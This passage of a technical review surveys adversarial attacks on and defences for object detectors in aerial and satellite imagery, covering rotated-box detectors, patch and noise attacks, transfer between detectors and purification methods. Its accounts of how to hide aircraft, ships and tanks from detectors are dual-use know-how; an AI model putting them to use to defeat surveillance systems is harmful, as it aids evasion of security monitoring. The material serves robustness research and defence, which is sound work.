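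Optimised perturbations target the detector's current weaknesses, but training on them takes many labelled images and usually lowers clean accuracy considerably. Training on random patches requires no attack, and masking uses bounding boxes the developer already has. But random colours may leave weaknesses that only an optimised pattern would expose, and the drop from 0.62 to 0.48 under a better attack suggests that some remain.

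ARMOR reached an AP of 1.00 on clean images, but ordinary fine-tuning also reached at least 0.98 on the same 63 images, so the test was too easy to reveal a moderate loss of accuracy. The test images also came from the same video as the training images. On the model cars, a harder test, the loss was considerable. A dataset such as DIOR or VisDrone, with many classes, many places and objects that an undefended detector often misses, would make the loss easier to judge.

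The comparison between random and optimised patches is also incomplete. *PBCAT* describes training with optimised patches and faint noise together, which gave large gains for person detectors, but that training used the much larger COCO dataset. Wang's team did not compare ARMOR with this method. They also did not report a test that replaced the random patches with optimised ones and kept the same masking. The instability of adversarial fine-tuning on 780 images may therefore not apply to optimised patches combined with masking.

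A developer could also combine ARMOR with a robust backbone. Wang and colleagues set aside methods that need a robust pre-trained model because one may not be available. That objection is fair for the YOLO detectors they used, but robust ImageNet backbones are public for Faster R-CNN and several other designs. Fine-tuning one of these with masks and random patches would need no more labels from the site than ARMOR does. Testing the result against both roof patches and whole-image noise would show whether the detector gains the benefits of both methods.

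## Detectors that predict rotated boxes

An oriented bounding box usually consists of five numbers for its centre, width, height and angle, which *RMK RetinaNet* (2026) writes as (x, y, w, h, θ). The angle helps most with long objects in crowded places. For example, if a ship 80 pixels long and 10 wide lies diagonally in the image, the smallest upright box around it is about 64 pixels square, and the ship fills only a fifth of it. If an identical ship lies alongside, with 12 pixels between the two centre lines, the upright boxes have an IoU of 0.60. Non-maximum suppression with a limit of 0.5 then deletes one of the boxes, and that ship is missed. Rotated boxes around the two ships would not overlap at all. *Oriented Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images using Deep Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives such missed detections as a main reason to use rotated boxes.

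### What a wrong angle costs

Suppose the detector gets the ship's centre and size right but turns the box by 20 degrees. The true and predicted boxes then cross in a small diamond, whose area is the square of the width divided by the sine of the angle:

$$\frac{10^2}{\sin 20^\circ} \approx 292, \qquad \mathrm{IoU} = \frac{292}{800+800-292} \approx 0.22$$

Rotating a square box about its centre, by contrast, never lowers its IoU with the original box below 0.71. The worst case is a 45-degree turn, where the overlap is a regular octagon that covers 83% of the square.

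| Turn of the box | Ship, 80 × 10 pixels | Car, 15 × 6 pixels | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 10° | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 20° | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 45° | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.71 |

The ship's box falls below an IoU of 0.5 when it is turned by just under 10 degrees, and the car's when it is turned by about 34. At a stricter threshold of 0.75, the ship's box can turn by only about 4 degrees. The angle therefore needs protecting as well as the class and the box's position and size, chiefly for long thin objects such as ships, bridges and lorries. An aircraft's box is often nearly square, so a wrong angle barely lowers its score, but the angle still matters to a user who needs to know which way the aircraft is parked.

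A wrong angle can also lead to a wrong class. *Oriented R-CNN for Object Detection* (2021) describes a two-stage detector whose proposed regions are rotated. If an attack turns the ship's proposed region by 20 degrees, only 37% of the region shows the ship and the rest shows water. The second stage can partly correct a poor proposal. Apparently nobody has measured how often an attack on the angle leads to a wrong class.

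### Why the loss jumps

A rectangle looks the same after half a turn, so a detector needs only a 180-degree range of angles, such as −90 to 90. Two boxes around a ship, one at 89 degrees and the other at −89, are only 2 degrees apart, but subtracting their angles gives 178. With angles in radians, the smooth L1 loss, a common choice for boxes, is 0.0006 for an ordinary 2-degree error. For the same error across the boundary, it is 2.6, over 4,000 times as much, although the IoU is 0.87 in both cases.

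Direct regression, in which the network outputs the angle as a single number, has a further problem at this boundary because the output changes continuously with the image. If a ship turns gradually from 89 to 91 degrees, the correct angle jumps from 89 to −89, but the network's output has to pass through the values in between, including 0, where the box lies across the ship. Some images near the boundary must therefore produce a badly wrong box. An attacker might need only a very small perturbation to reach one of them, though no published test seems to have tried this.

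Changing the representation of the angle can remove the jump. For example, a detector can predict cos 2θ and sin 2θ instead of θ, because each has nearly the same value at 89 and −89 degrees. *Wholly-WOOD* (2025) tests a related encoding together with a loss that accounts for the wrap-around. Its detector reached an AP50 of 72.3% on DOTA with both, 27.6% without the loss, and 0.8% without the encoding. That detector had to learn angles without angle labels, which made it unusually fragile. The gains are smaller with full labels. In *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026), a more continuous range of angles raised mAP on DOTA from 47.7% to 49.0%, and a separate angle loss raised it to 50.2%.

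Another approach treats the angle as a classification problem, for example with 180 classes of one degree each. The training labels give partial credit to neighbouring classes and treat the last class as a neighbour of the first. *Real-Time Oriented Object Detection Transformer in Remote Sensing Images* (2026) similarly predicts a probability for each range of angles and then refines these probabilities in steps. The prediction no longer has to pass through wrong angles to reach the right one, but an attacker can raise the score of a distant class and make the box jump straight to that angle.

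A Gaussian form replaces the rectangle with a smooth oval blob that has the same centre, direction and proportions. Its covariance matrix Σ describes how far it spreads in each direction. *Enhancing Rotated Object Detection via Anisotropic Gaussian Bounding Box and Bhattacharyya Distance* (2025) compares predicted and true blobs with a distance that, for two blobs with the same centre, is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\det\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2)\right)}{\sqrt{\det\Sigma_1\,\det\Sigma_2}}$$

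If the ship's blob has standard deviations of 40 and 5 pixels, D is 0.009 for a 2-degree error on either side of the boundary and 0.52 for a 20-degree error. A plain Gaussian fitted to a square gives a circular blob, so D is zero at every angle. The loss therefore penalises a wrong angle in roughly the same cases as IoU does.

Some detectors predict corners instead of an angle. Gliding Vertex, for example, slides each corner along a side of the upright box, which reduces the jump, according to *Oriented Object Detection in Aerial Images Based on Area Ratio of Parallelogram* (2021). But a list of corners has its own boundary problem. If the four predicted corners are correct but in a different order from the label, the loss is large even though the shape is correct.

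### Attacks on rotated detectors

Detectors that predict rotated boxes are about as easy to attack as those that predict upright ones. In *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PGD to attack the box outputs of Oriented R-CNN on DOTA images. AP50 fell from 83.3% without an attack to 50.7% at ε = 1, 30.3% at ε = 2, 15.1% at ε = 4 and 10.0% at ε = 8. Attacking the class outputs instead reduced AP50 to 14.3% at ε = 8. The 83.3% is higher than the 75.9% the detector's developers reported on DOTA, probably because Li, Xu and colleagues tested on the validation images, which many developers add to the training set.

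Their own attack, LGP, tries to make every object disappear, and it penalises visible changes to the image instead of setting a fixed limit on them. Under this attack, Oriented R-CNN scored 4.0% and seven other rotated-box detectors scored 4.9% to 23.1%. The higher scores partly reflect the attack's settings. RoI Transformer, another two-stage detector, scored 20.8% under the standard version but only 9.0% when the attack targeted more of the candidate boxes around each object.

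*FFA* (2024) presents an attack that alters only the pixels inside detected boxes and pushes the network's features there towards those of empty background. On 1,500 tiles from DOTA, it cut the AP50 of seven rotated detectors from 77.6–87.4% to 3.3–21.6%. Background pixels can still matter. When Li, Xu and colleagues designed PGD noise for a whole image and then deleted it outside the objects, Oriented R-CNN's score rose from 10.0% to 54.4%. An attacker restricted to the objects has to design the noise for them from the start.

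Neither LGP nor *FFA* directly targets the angle. LGP is designed to change the width, height and centre of each box, and it leaves the target angle unchanged, though it also rewards a lower overlap with the true box, which a wrong angle could produce. The box term in *FFA* measures only the distance between centres. When LGP attacked only the class, Oriented R-CNN kept 21.6%. Adding the width and height lowered this to 10.9%, and then adding the position lowered it to 10.5%. An equivalent test for the angle would show how much an attacker gains by turning boxes, and it would need to report ships and aircraft separately.

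An attacker may want to change the predicted class but keep the box. The FFA attack does this, and was tested on 1,000 aircraft images and 1,000 car images from UCAS-AOD. In one test, it made Rotated RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, report aircraft as roundabouts, and the detector's AP for aircraft fell from 89.1% to 0.9%. The attack left the boxes almost unchanged: the detector drew 3,411 roundabout boxes that passed an IoU threshold of 0.75, compared with 3,457 aircraft boxes before the attack. Across the three false classes tested, one-stage detectors kept an AP of 0.9% to 7.8% on aircraft, and two-stage detectors kept 12.1% to 19.0%. This pattern did not hold on DOTA, where the attack affected the two-stage Oriented R-CNN most.

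*Task-Specific Importance-Awareness Matters* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) also presents attacks that change an object's class while moving its box as little as possible. The team tested eleven detectors on DIOR and DOTA and found that the method extends to oriented detection. An operator who filters the output for aircraft would miss any that had been relabelled, and a check for missing or oddly placed boxes would not catch the change.

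### Corruption and cloud

Researchers have tested rotated detectors more systematically against accidental damage to images. *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2023) tested eleven detectors, all trained only on clean images, on two new benchmarks. DOTA-C applies 19 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and compression, to the DOTA test images at five strengths. DOTA-Cloudy overlays the same images with clouds taken from Landsat 8 satellite pictures.

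Of the eleven detectors, ReDet held up best under both corruption and cloud. It kept 59.9% of its clean AP50 under the average corruption, while the other ten kept between 52.5% and 54.6%. Under cloud it kept 86.3%, compared with 78.9% to 81.5% for the others. He and colleagues credit its rotation-invariant design. ReDet's features turn along with the image, and it then lines them up with each object's direction, so a ship produces nearly the same features whichever way it points. But ReDet's backbone also differs from the ResNet-50 in the other detectors, so rotation invariance may not be the only cause. Randomly rotating the training images raised RoI Transformer's average score under corruption from 39.9% to 41.2% but lowered Rotated RetinaNet's from 37.3% to 36.5%.

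The backbone made a larger difference. Under corruption, RoI Transformer kept 52.5% of its clean score with a ResNet-50 and 63.8% with a ConvNeXt-T of similar size. It kept 61.5% with a much larger Swin Transformer, and a deeper ResNet brought no real gain. The cloud results are a less certain guide to real weather. Landsat pixels are 30 metres wide, so the clouds come from scenes about 30 kilometres across, and the software lays those same shapes over a single harbour or airport.

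These results are not evidence of adversarial robustness, since nobody designed the snow or cloud to fool a detector, and He and colleagues say they did not consider adversarial perturbations. Adversarial noise can do similar damage with much less visible changes to the image. Oriented R-CNN kept 54% of its accuracy under the average DOTA-C corruption, which is often severe enough to make the image hard for a person to interpret too. PGD noise left 61% at ε = 1 and only 36% at ε = 2, and it is practically invisible at both strengths.

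The detectors also rank differently in the two kinds of test. The next table shows the share of clean AP50 that each detector kept in both. The attack comes from *FFA* and was made separately for each detector.

| Detector | Average DOTA-C corruption | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|
| ReDet | 60% | 23% |
| Rotated RetinaNet | 55% | 11% |
| Rotated FCOS | 55% | 12% |
| S²A-Net | 54% | 6% |
| Oriented R-CNN | 54% | 4% |
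| RoI Transformer | 52% | 21% |

RoI Transformer did worst under corruption but second best under attack. ReDet did best in both columns, though the attack still removed more than three quarters of its accuracy. ReDet's design may help a little against attackers, or the attack may have been poorly tuned to it. In tests by its developers, LGP, a similar attack, was weak against both ReDet and RoI Transformer at the standard settings, but stronger settings more than halved RoI Transformer's score. A fair comparison would give every detector the same attack budget and tune the attack to each one.

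### What adversarial training would have to cover

No published study appears to have adversarially trained a detector that predicts rotated boxes. In papers on oriented detection, such as *RMK RetinaNet*, "robust" usually means robust to natural variation in size, direction and background. The training experiments on HRSC2016 and UCAS-AOD used SSD, which predicts upright boxes, although both datasets have oriented labels. Wang and colleagues developed ARMOR with YOLO detectors that predict upright boxes, and Ci and colleagues' method has no term for the angle. The adversarial pre-training of Zhang, Lam and colleagues could in principle be used for an oriented detector, because it trains the backbone before any detection head is attached.

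The usual detection loss, with its class and box terms, would need a third term for the angle. One possible form is

$$L = \sum_i \left[\, l_{cls,i} + l_{reg,i} + \lambda\, e_i\left(1-\cos 2(\hat\theta_i-\theta_i)\right)\right], \qquad e_i = \frac{\text{length}_i-\text{width}_i}{\text{length}_i+\text{width}_i}$$

The cosine gives errors of 2 and 178 degrees the same angle term. With a plain difference, the attack could produce a large loss by pushing a ship's angle across the boundary, and the developer would then be training the detector against a harmless change. The factor e is 0.78 for the ship, 0.43 for the car and 0 for a square, so none of the attack's budget goes to rotating square objects. A Gaussian loss, or one based on the IoU of the rotated boxes, would weight the angle by shape automatically. The weight λ sets how much the angle counts overall.

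Many oriented detectors need a fourth term for "centreness", a score for how close a prediction point lies to the middle of its object. *Gradient-Guided Orientation Learning for Weakly Supervised Oriented Object Detection* (2026) uses a training loss with separate parts for the angle, box, class and centreness. FCOS-type detectors multiply the class score by the centreness, so an attacker can hide a ship by lowering the centreness alone. Training that ignores this output would leave the detector open to that attack. Two-stage detectors would also need protection for the angles of the first-stage proposals.

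More loss terms create more chances of conflict, since a pixel change that rotates the predicted box may improve the class prediction. A developer could extend Zhang and Wang's separate attacks to the angle, but each additional output would require another attack on every image. Such refinements added little on PASCAL VOC, so it would make sense to start with a robust backbone and a joint attack on all the loss terms, and to add separate attacks only if the angle proved to be a weak point.

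Ships in HRSC2016 would be a natural first test, because nearly all of them are long and thin and an undefended Oriented R-CNN reaches 96.5% mAP on them. However, the dataset is small, and DOTA would better show how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. *Fourier Angle Alignment for Oriented Object Detection in Remote Sensing* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reached 78.7% mAP on DOTA, the best result at the time for training and testing at a single image scale. That is less than three points above Oriented R-CNN's score from 2021. If adversarial training lowered mAP by ten points, as it did on VOC even with a robust backbone, the loss would be more than three times the gain made in those five years.

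## Attacks made on one detector and used on another

An attacker who doesn't have the defender's detector can design a perturbation on a different one, called a surrogate, and use it against the target. To measure how well this works, researchers use a table of source models against target models. Cells where the source and target are the same show white-box attacks, and all the others show transfer attacks.

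### Why perturbations transfer

Suppose an attacker takes one step of size ε against detector A, following the gradient g^A of its loss. For a small step, the loss of detector B changes by about

$$\Delta L_B \approx \varepsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g^A_i)\, g^B_i$$

where i runs over the pixels. A pixel raises B's loss if the two gradients have the same sign there, and lowers it if they don't. If B's gradient is equally large at every pixel and the signs agree on 60% of them, the attack raises B's loss by 0.6 − 0.4 = 20% as much as an attack designed for B. At 50% agreement it has no effect.

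Agreement can exceed 50% because detectors learn similar features. *ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) mapped the parts of 306 twin-engined jets that most affected the scores of three detectors, and in all three these were mainly the wings and the front and middle of the fuselage. Many detectors also start from the same public backbone weights, and training on overhead images only partly changes them. Detectors trained on the same images can also learn the same accidental cues. In the overhead transfer tests below, the source and target detectors were trained on the same dataset, so the results probably overstate what an attacker without the defender's data could do.

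### Ten detectors and a patch for each

Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, trained ten detectors on DOTA and for each one designed a patch to hide aircraft from it. They tested every patch on every detector. The table gives AP in per cent for five of the ten, with each detector's output on clean images treated as correct.

| Patch on the aircraft | YOLOv2 | YOLOv5s | YOLOv5l | Faster R-CNN | Swin Transformer |
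|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| made for YOLOv2 | 6.3 | 73.1 | 78.8 | 68.9 | 86.0 |
| made for YOLOv5s | 9.3 | 63.6 | 74.1 | 53.7 | 83.8 |
| made for YOLOv5l | 11.7 | 67.2 | 72.1 | 56.4 | 84.3 |
| made for Faster R-CNN | 14.3 | 80.6 | 84.4 | 32.9 | 80.1 |
| made for Swin Transformer | 66.1 | 83.8 | 86.3 | 29.6 | 73.6 |
| random noise | 94.2 | 95.2 | 96.7 | 81.4 | 89.1 |

Averaged over all ten detectors, AP was 56.4% with a patch made for the detector under attack, 66.1% with a patch made for another detector, and 91.5% with a patch of noise, which only covers part of the aircraft. Measured from the noise result, transferred patches lowered AP by nearly three quarters as much as patches made for the detector. The paper's summary reports a much larger black-box drop of 85.48 points, but this is the best result against YOLOv2, by far the weakest target. Against Swin Transformer, no transferred patch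 lowered AP more than about ten points below the noise result.

Results for individual pairs of patch and detector are unreliable. Seven of the nine patches made for other detectors worked better against YOLOv5n, the smallest YOLOv5, than the patch made for it, so the optimisation of that patch must have stopped well short of the strongest attack. Patch resolution also made a large difference in some cases. With the YOLOv2 patch, Faster R-CNN had an AP of 68.9% when the patch was 50 pixels wide before scaling and 14.6% when it was 150 pixels wide.

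Patches placed beside the aircraft also transferred. They reduced average AP to 49.0% on the detector they were made on and to 59.8% on others. This effect is much stronger than the one Adhikari's team found for a patch beside an aircraft, but Lian and colleagues did not test random patches in that position, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the adversarial pattern.

### Patterns around the aircraft

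*CBA*, from the same group, presents a contextual background patch that surrounds the aircraft without covering it. The group printed a patch for each of 20 detectors and photographed 18 model aircraft at 1:400 scale on each patch. They measured each detector's average confidence in the aircraft, counting anything below 0.2 as zero.

The patch made for YOLOv5n hid all 18 aircraft from seven other detectors, including RetinaNet and Cascade R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN with extra refinement stages. The paper's text reports an average confidence of about 0.2 or less for every black-box target, but its full table lists 0.39 for the medium-sized YOLOv5m, which scored 0.90 without a patch. The patch made for YOLOv2 hid every aircraft from YOLOv2 but hardly affected YOLOv5s, whose confidence was 0.89 with the patch and 0.90 without it.

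The group suggests that a poor detector such as YOLOv2 gives the attack too little information to fool a better one. The 2022 benchmark doesn't fit this explanation well, because Swin Transformer was the hardest target for transferred patches, yet the patch made for it was one of those that transferred worst. The YOLOv5n patch transferred worst of all ten in 2022 but was among the best in the later test. How well an attack transfers therefore depends on its design as well as on the surrogate.

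The digital tests alone would have been misleading about these patterns. With the pattern pasted beside the aircraft, YOLOv2 kept an AP of 62.6% against the patch made on it, but that same patch later hid every model aircraft placed on it. Patches from the 2022 method had little effect when placed under the models at the same size, so a busy background alone is probably not the cause. But a full-size pattern would have to be large, at least 36 metres across for an airliner with a 36-metre wingspan.

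### From a small YOLO to a large one

Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas (*Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, 2023) used YOLOv5 Small (7.2 million parameters), pretrained on COCO, to design a patch for hiding cars in VisDrone images. They tested the same patch on YOLOv5 Large (46.5 million parameters) and on versions of both models trained from scratch. An attack succeeded if the detector no longer found a car it had found before.

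| Target | Starting weights | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 Small (the source) | COCO | 78.1% |
| YOLOv5 Small | none | 75.7% |
| YOLOv5 Large | COCO | 79.0% |
| YOLOv5 Large | none | 69.0% |

The patch transferred almost perfectly to the larger model that also started from COCO weights, and somewhat less well to the one trained from scratch. This would be consistent with shared pre-training helping attacks transfer, but the team considers the differences to be within the error of its repeated experiments. Patch size mattered much more than the choice of model. Reducing the patch from 30% to 20% of the car's box cut the attack's success rate on the source model from 78% to 41%.

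These results apply only to fairly large objects, because the researchers removed objects that filled less than 0.05% of the image, or about 14 by 14 pixels in a 640 by 640 image. They also tested only one family of detectors.

### Faint noise between generations of YOLO

Whole-image noise transfers poorly unless the attacker designs it for that purpose. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AdvYOLO*, attacked recent YOLO models on HRSC2016 and on NWPU VHR-10, a satellite and aerial dataset with ten classes. They used ε = 20, two and a half times the usual budget of 8. Their success rate is the share of mAP that the target loses:

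$$\text{success} = 1-\frac{\text{mAP under attack}}{\text{mAP on clean images}}$$

A plain iterative attack had a success rate of about 99% on the model it was made on and under 25% on other YOLO models. Dai's team built a surrogate that runs the convolution blocks of YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11 side by side and merges their outputs. They also averaged the attack's direction over successive steps and made the attack less sensitive to small shifts of the image. The average success rate on other models rose to 67.53% on NWPU VHR-10 and 90.71% on HRSC2016.

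The budget accounts for part of this. On NWPU VHR-10, the transfer rate was 37.80% at ε = 10, about 68% at ε = 20 and 82.40% at ε = 30. The test also favoured the attacker, because the surrogate contains blocks from several of the target models. Because mAP here covers IoU thresholds up to 0.95, looser boxes lower it too, so a success rate of 90% does not mean that 90% of the ships disappeared.

### Does the head or the backbone matter more?

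Li and colleagues found that attacks on ordinary photographs transfer more easily between detection heads than between backbones. They combined three heads with two backbones, adversarially trained all six detectors on COCO, and attacked each one with noise generated using the others. The table gives AP50 in per cent for two of the attacked detectors at ε = 4.

| Target | Clean | Noise made on the target | Same backbone, different head | Different backbone |
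|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN-DETR with ResNet-50 | 49.1 | 27.7 | 33.9–34.0 | 35.3–35.9 |
| Faster R-CNN with ConvNeXt-T | 55.4 | 32.4 | 36.3 (from FCOS) | 41.0–42.6 |

Changing the backbone reduced the damage in both cases, but only slightly for DN-DETR. Even with a different backbone, the noise caused a drop more than half as large as a white-box attack did. Detectors with the same backbone also started from the same pre-trained weights, so the test doesn't show whether the shared design or the shared weights made the attack transfer.

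Some results from overhead imagery fit this finding. In the 2022 benchmark, the four larger YOLOv5 models averaged 70.8% AP under their own patches, 73.2% under patches made for one another, and 83.1% under patches made for Faster R-CNN, SSD and Swin Transformer. In the tests with model aircraft, YOLOv5l's confidence was between 0.11 and 0.20 under patches from three other YOLOv5 models, 0.46 under the Faster R-CNN patch and 0.53 under the Swin Transformer patch. But YOLOv5 models share both backbone and head designs, so these comparisons cannot separate their effects.

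Other results don't fit. Cascade R-CNN's confidence was 0.22 under the patch made for Faster R-CNN, a closely related detector, but zero under the patch made for YOLOv5n. Dai and colleagues come closest to changing only the head. They used two versions of YOLOv5s, an older one whose head adjusts preset candidate boxes and a newer one whose head predicts boxes directly, and report that noise made on the older version transferred poorly to the newer one.

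*Semantic change detection*, which labels how land cover has changed between two images, offers some indirect support. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) reports an average success rate of 88.11% when attacks were used on the model they were made on and 4.43% when they were used on a different one. The highest transfer rate, 26.59%, was between two models with the same type of encoder, which corresponds to a detector's backbone, but the rate in the opposite direction was only 12.76%.

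The evidence from overhead imagery therefore supports the claim that attacks transfer between models of the same family, but not yet the claim that the backbone affects transfer more than the head does. Repeating Li's experiment on DOTA or DIOR would test the second claim directly. Including two copies of one backbone with different pre-trained weights would show whether transfer depends on the backbone's design or its weights.

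### Attacks that need only the detector's output

An attacker who can submit images to the detector and read its output doesn't need a surrogate. Guo and colleagues put four plain-coloured squares on each of 407 aircraft in DIOR images and used an evolutionary search to choose the squares' positions and colours. The search keeps changes that lower the detector's confidence and doesn't need the detector's parameters or gradients.

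| Squares on the aircraft | YOLOv3u | YOLOv5u | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.7% | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| random noise | 7.1% | 3.0% | 11.3% |
| search over the whole box | 71.5% | 70.8% | 95.1% |
| search in sensitive regions | 78.9% | 79.6% | 88.2% |

The table gives the share of aircraft that each detector missed. In the same tests, the white-box patch from the 2022 benchmark hid 59% of the aircraft from YOLOv5u and 89% from Faster R-CNN. The comparison is not quite even, because the search tailors its squares to each aircraft, whereas the 2022 method designs one pattern for all of them.

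Guo's team ran the search separately on each detector and did not test the resulting squares on the other two. The similar maps of sensitive regions suggest that the squares might transfer, but two detectors can depend on the same wing and still respond differently to a given colour.

The search needs many queries and is guided by confidence scores. An operator could make it harder by limiting queries and withholding the scores, though Guo's team did not test either measure. Neither would stop an attacker who runs the search on a similar public detector and then uses the result against the operator's detector.

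### What a defender can gain from secrecy and variety

Researchers have tested how much it helps to keep a detector's parameters secret, at least when attackers have the same training data. In the 2022 benchmark, white-box patches removed 35 points of AP beyond the effect of noise, and secrecy recovered about 10 of them on average. Secrecy helped much more against Dai's plain noise attack, but much less once the attack was designed to transfer. In the ARMOR tests, a transferred patch was likewise weaker than one made with knowledge of the defence. Secrecy is therefore a useful extra, but white-box results are the better basis for judging a detector.

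A common public backbone probably weakens this protection, because an attacker can build a surrogate from the same weights. The VisDrone and COCO results suggest this, but none of these studies compares a public backbone with a private one on overhead images. This risk is not a good reason to avoid public backbones made robust on ImageNet, because they helped detectors resist attacks on PASCAL VOC even when the attacker had all the weights.

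Running several detectors together might also help, provided that the same attack doesn't fool them all. Li and colleagues suggest that their transfer finding could lead to better ensembles, which would mean varying the backbones as well as the heads. They did not build one, and none of the overhead studies here tests a defensive ensemble either.

The VisDrone results illustrate the risk of combining detectors that are too similar. If the success rates of 78.1% and 79.0% refer to the same cars, the patch must hide at least 57.1% of them from both models, since 78.1 + 79.0 − 100 = 57.1. Adding the larger model would then recover at most about a fifth of the cars. A detector from another family would probably recover more, but would need extra computation. Accepting a detection from either model would also let through both models' false alarms.

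Attackers can also use ensembles. Dai's team compared its merged surrogate with an attack on three YOLO models at once, and the transfer rates were within one percentage point. A fair test of a defensive ensemble would therefore attack all its members together and also transfer noise from models outside it.

### Other sensors and resolutions

None of these experiments measures whether attacks transfer between sensors or between ground sample distances. The 2022 benchmark tested two patch resolutions, but on the same images. Shrinking the image slightly stopped one of the Hartnett team's digital patches from working even on the detector it was designed to attack, so an attack designed for one camera could well fail on another.

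A direct test would be to design patches on images at 0.15 metres per pixel and apply them to images at 0.3 metres per pixel, first with the same detector and then with a different one. The test could also include a thermal or radar sensor. A printed colour pattern may barely show up in thermal or radar images, so adding a second kind of sensor could protect an aircraft detector better than adding a second backbone.

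## Removing the perturbation before detection

An operator can also try to clean each image before detection. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) calls this adversarial purification and defines it as removing perturbations without retraining the model. The simplest methods compress or smooth the whole image. Others find a patch and cover or repaint it, or redraw the image with a generative model. The software has to process every image because nobody knows which ones an attacker has altered. In overhead images, it may also remove the objects the operator is looking for.

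### Compression and smoothing

JPEG compression divides an image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most coarsely for the finest ones. Suppose the rounding step for one pattern is 20 and its strength is 43, which JPEG stores as 40. If adversarial noise raises the strength to 48, JPEG still stores 40 and the noise disappears. But if the noise raises it to 51, JPEG stores 60, which makes the noise larger.

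Smoothing replaces each pixel with an average or median of its neighbours, which removes isolated odd pixels. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) reduces contrast only in regions where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they often do in a patch.

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) tested these methods on 1,000 xView images with a Faster R-CNN detector. The attacker placed one square patch at a random position in each image and could give its pixels any value. An unaware attacker designed the patch against the detector alone, while an adaptive attacker designed it against both the detector and the cleaning step. The table gives mAP in per cent at an IoU of 0.5. SAC is the paper's own method.

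| Defence | Clean | Unaware, 100-pixel patch | Adaptive, 100-pixel patch | Adaptive, 50-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 27.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| JPEG compression | 23.3 | 15.9 | 8.3 | 11.2 |
| smoothing | 21.8 | 12.4 | 6.5 | 11.0 |
| LGS | 19.1 | 9.8 | 5.4 | 8.2 |
| adversarial training on patches | 22.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 12.1 |
| SAC | 27.2 | 23.2 | 22.1 | 24.4 |

JPEG compression tripled the detector's accuracy against an attacker unaware of the defense, but most of that gain disappeared when the attacker adapted to it. Local gradients smoothing (LGS) lowered accuracy on clean images by 8.1 points and gave almost no protection against an adaptive attack.

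### Finding a patch and covering it

SAC, short for Segment and Complete, starts with a small network that estimates for each pixel whether it belongs to a patch. Liu's team trained this network on 55,000 attacked images, then attacked the network itself and trained it on the results. An attacker may still hide part of the patch from the network, so the next step, shape completion, assumes that the patch is a square of one of a few known sizes. For a patch s pixels wide, the software covers every square whose mask M_s satisfies

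$$d_H(\hat{M}, M_s) \le \gamma s^2$$

Here M̂ is the network's mask, d_H counts the pixels on which the two masks disagree, and γ is the allowed share of error. With s = 100 and γ = 0.2, the network can mislabel 2,000 pixels and the software will still cover the whole patch. The software then paints the covered area black and passes the image to the detector.

Much of SAC's protection on xView came from its assumption about the patch's shape. Under an adaptive 100-pixel patch, mAP was 11.1% with the basic network, 15.4% after that network was adversarially trained and 22.1% with shape completion. SAC also worked well against circles, rectangles and ellipses with the same number of pixels as the square patches.

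The test provides little evidence about a patch on a car. The patch sizes assumed for xView ran from 25 to 100 pixels, or 7.5 to 30 metres on the ground at 0.3 metres per pixel, and even the smallest is longer than a car. A 4-by-3-pixel roof patch would need a different set of sizes, and the network would have very few pixels to recognise it from.

### Repainting the hole

Covering a patch that lies on an object also covers part of the object. *A Cascade Defense Method for Multidomain Adversarial Attacks under Remote Sensing Detection* (2022) therefore adds a repainting step. The software first measures the contrast between neighbouring pixels separately in red, green and blue, and compares the three results:

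$$E = |g_R-g_G| + |g_G-g_B| + |g_B-g_R|$$

At the edge between a grey roof and a darker road, the three contrasts might all be 0.5, so E is zero. At a coloured edge inside a patch, they might be 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so E is 1.4. The software amplifies the high values, draws a rectangle around each group of them and removes the contents. A network trained on ImageNet then fills each hole using the surrounding image. The researchers also trained the detector on images with randomly erased rectangles, so it could recognise partly repainted objects.

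They tested this on 100 satellite images of tanks, with a patch on each tank. The table gives AP in per cent, counting only boxes that scored at least 0.6.

| Detector | No attack | Patch, no defence | Patch, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 68.6 | 0.0 | 66.5 |
| YOLOv4 | 97.6 | 0.0 | 95.4 |

The recovery is almost complete, but the conditions were favourable. The patches' width and height were only about a fifth of the tank's longest side, and accuracy fell as the patches grew. The IoU requirement for YOLOv4 was a lenient 0.2. Tanks also tend to have dull paint, whereas a bright red car on grey asphalt can produce coloured edges like a patch's. The researchers blurred some patches to make them harder to find, but they did not optimise any patch against the defence. They state that a defence should not reduce accuracy on clean images, yet they give no clean-image score with the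 cleaning step applied.

Removing a patch does not always let the detector find the object again. In one example image from Wang and colleagues' ARMOR tests, PAD, another method that locates and masks patches, covered only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car under that patch.

### Redrawing the image with a diffusion model

Because a diffusion model can remove noise, it can also purify an attacked image. The software first adds noise of its own, which drowns the adversarial pattern, and then has the model remove all the noise step by step. The noisy image is

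$$x_T = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}\,\epsilon$$

where x is the attacked image, ε here stands for random noise instead of the attacker's budget, and ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of steps T grows. If ᾱ is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, or about 40 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. That easily swamps a perturbation of 8.

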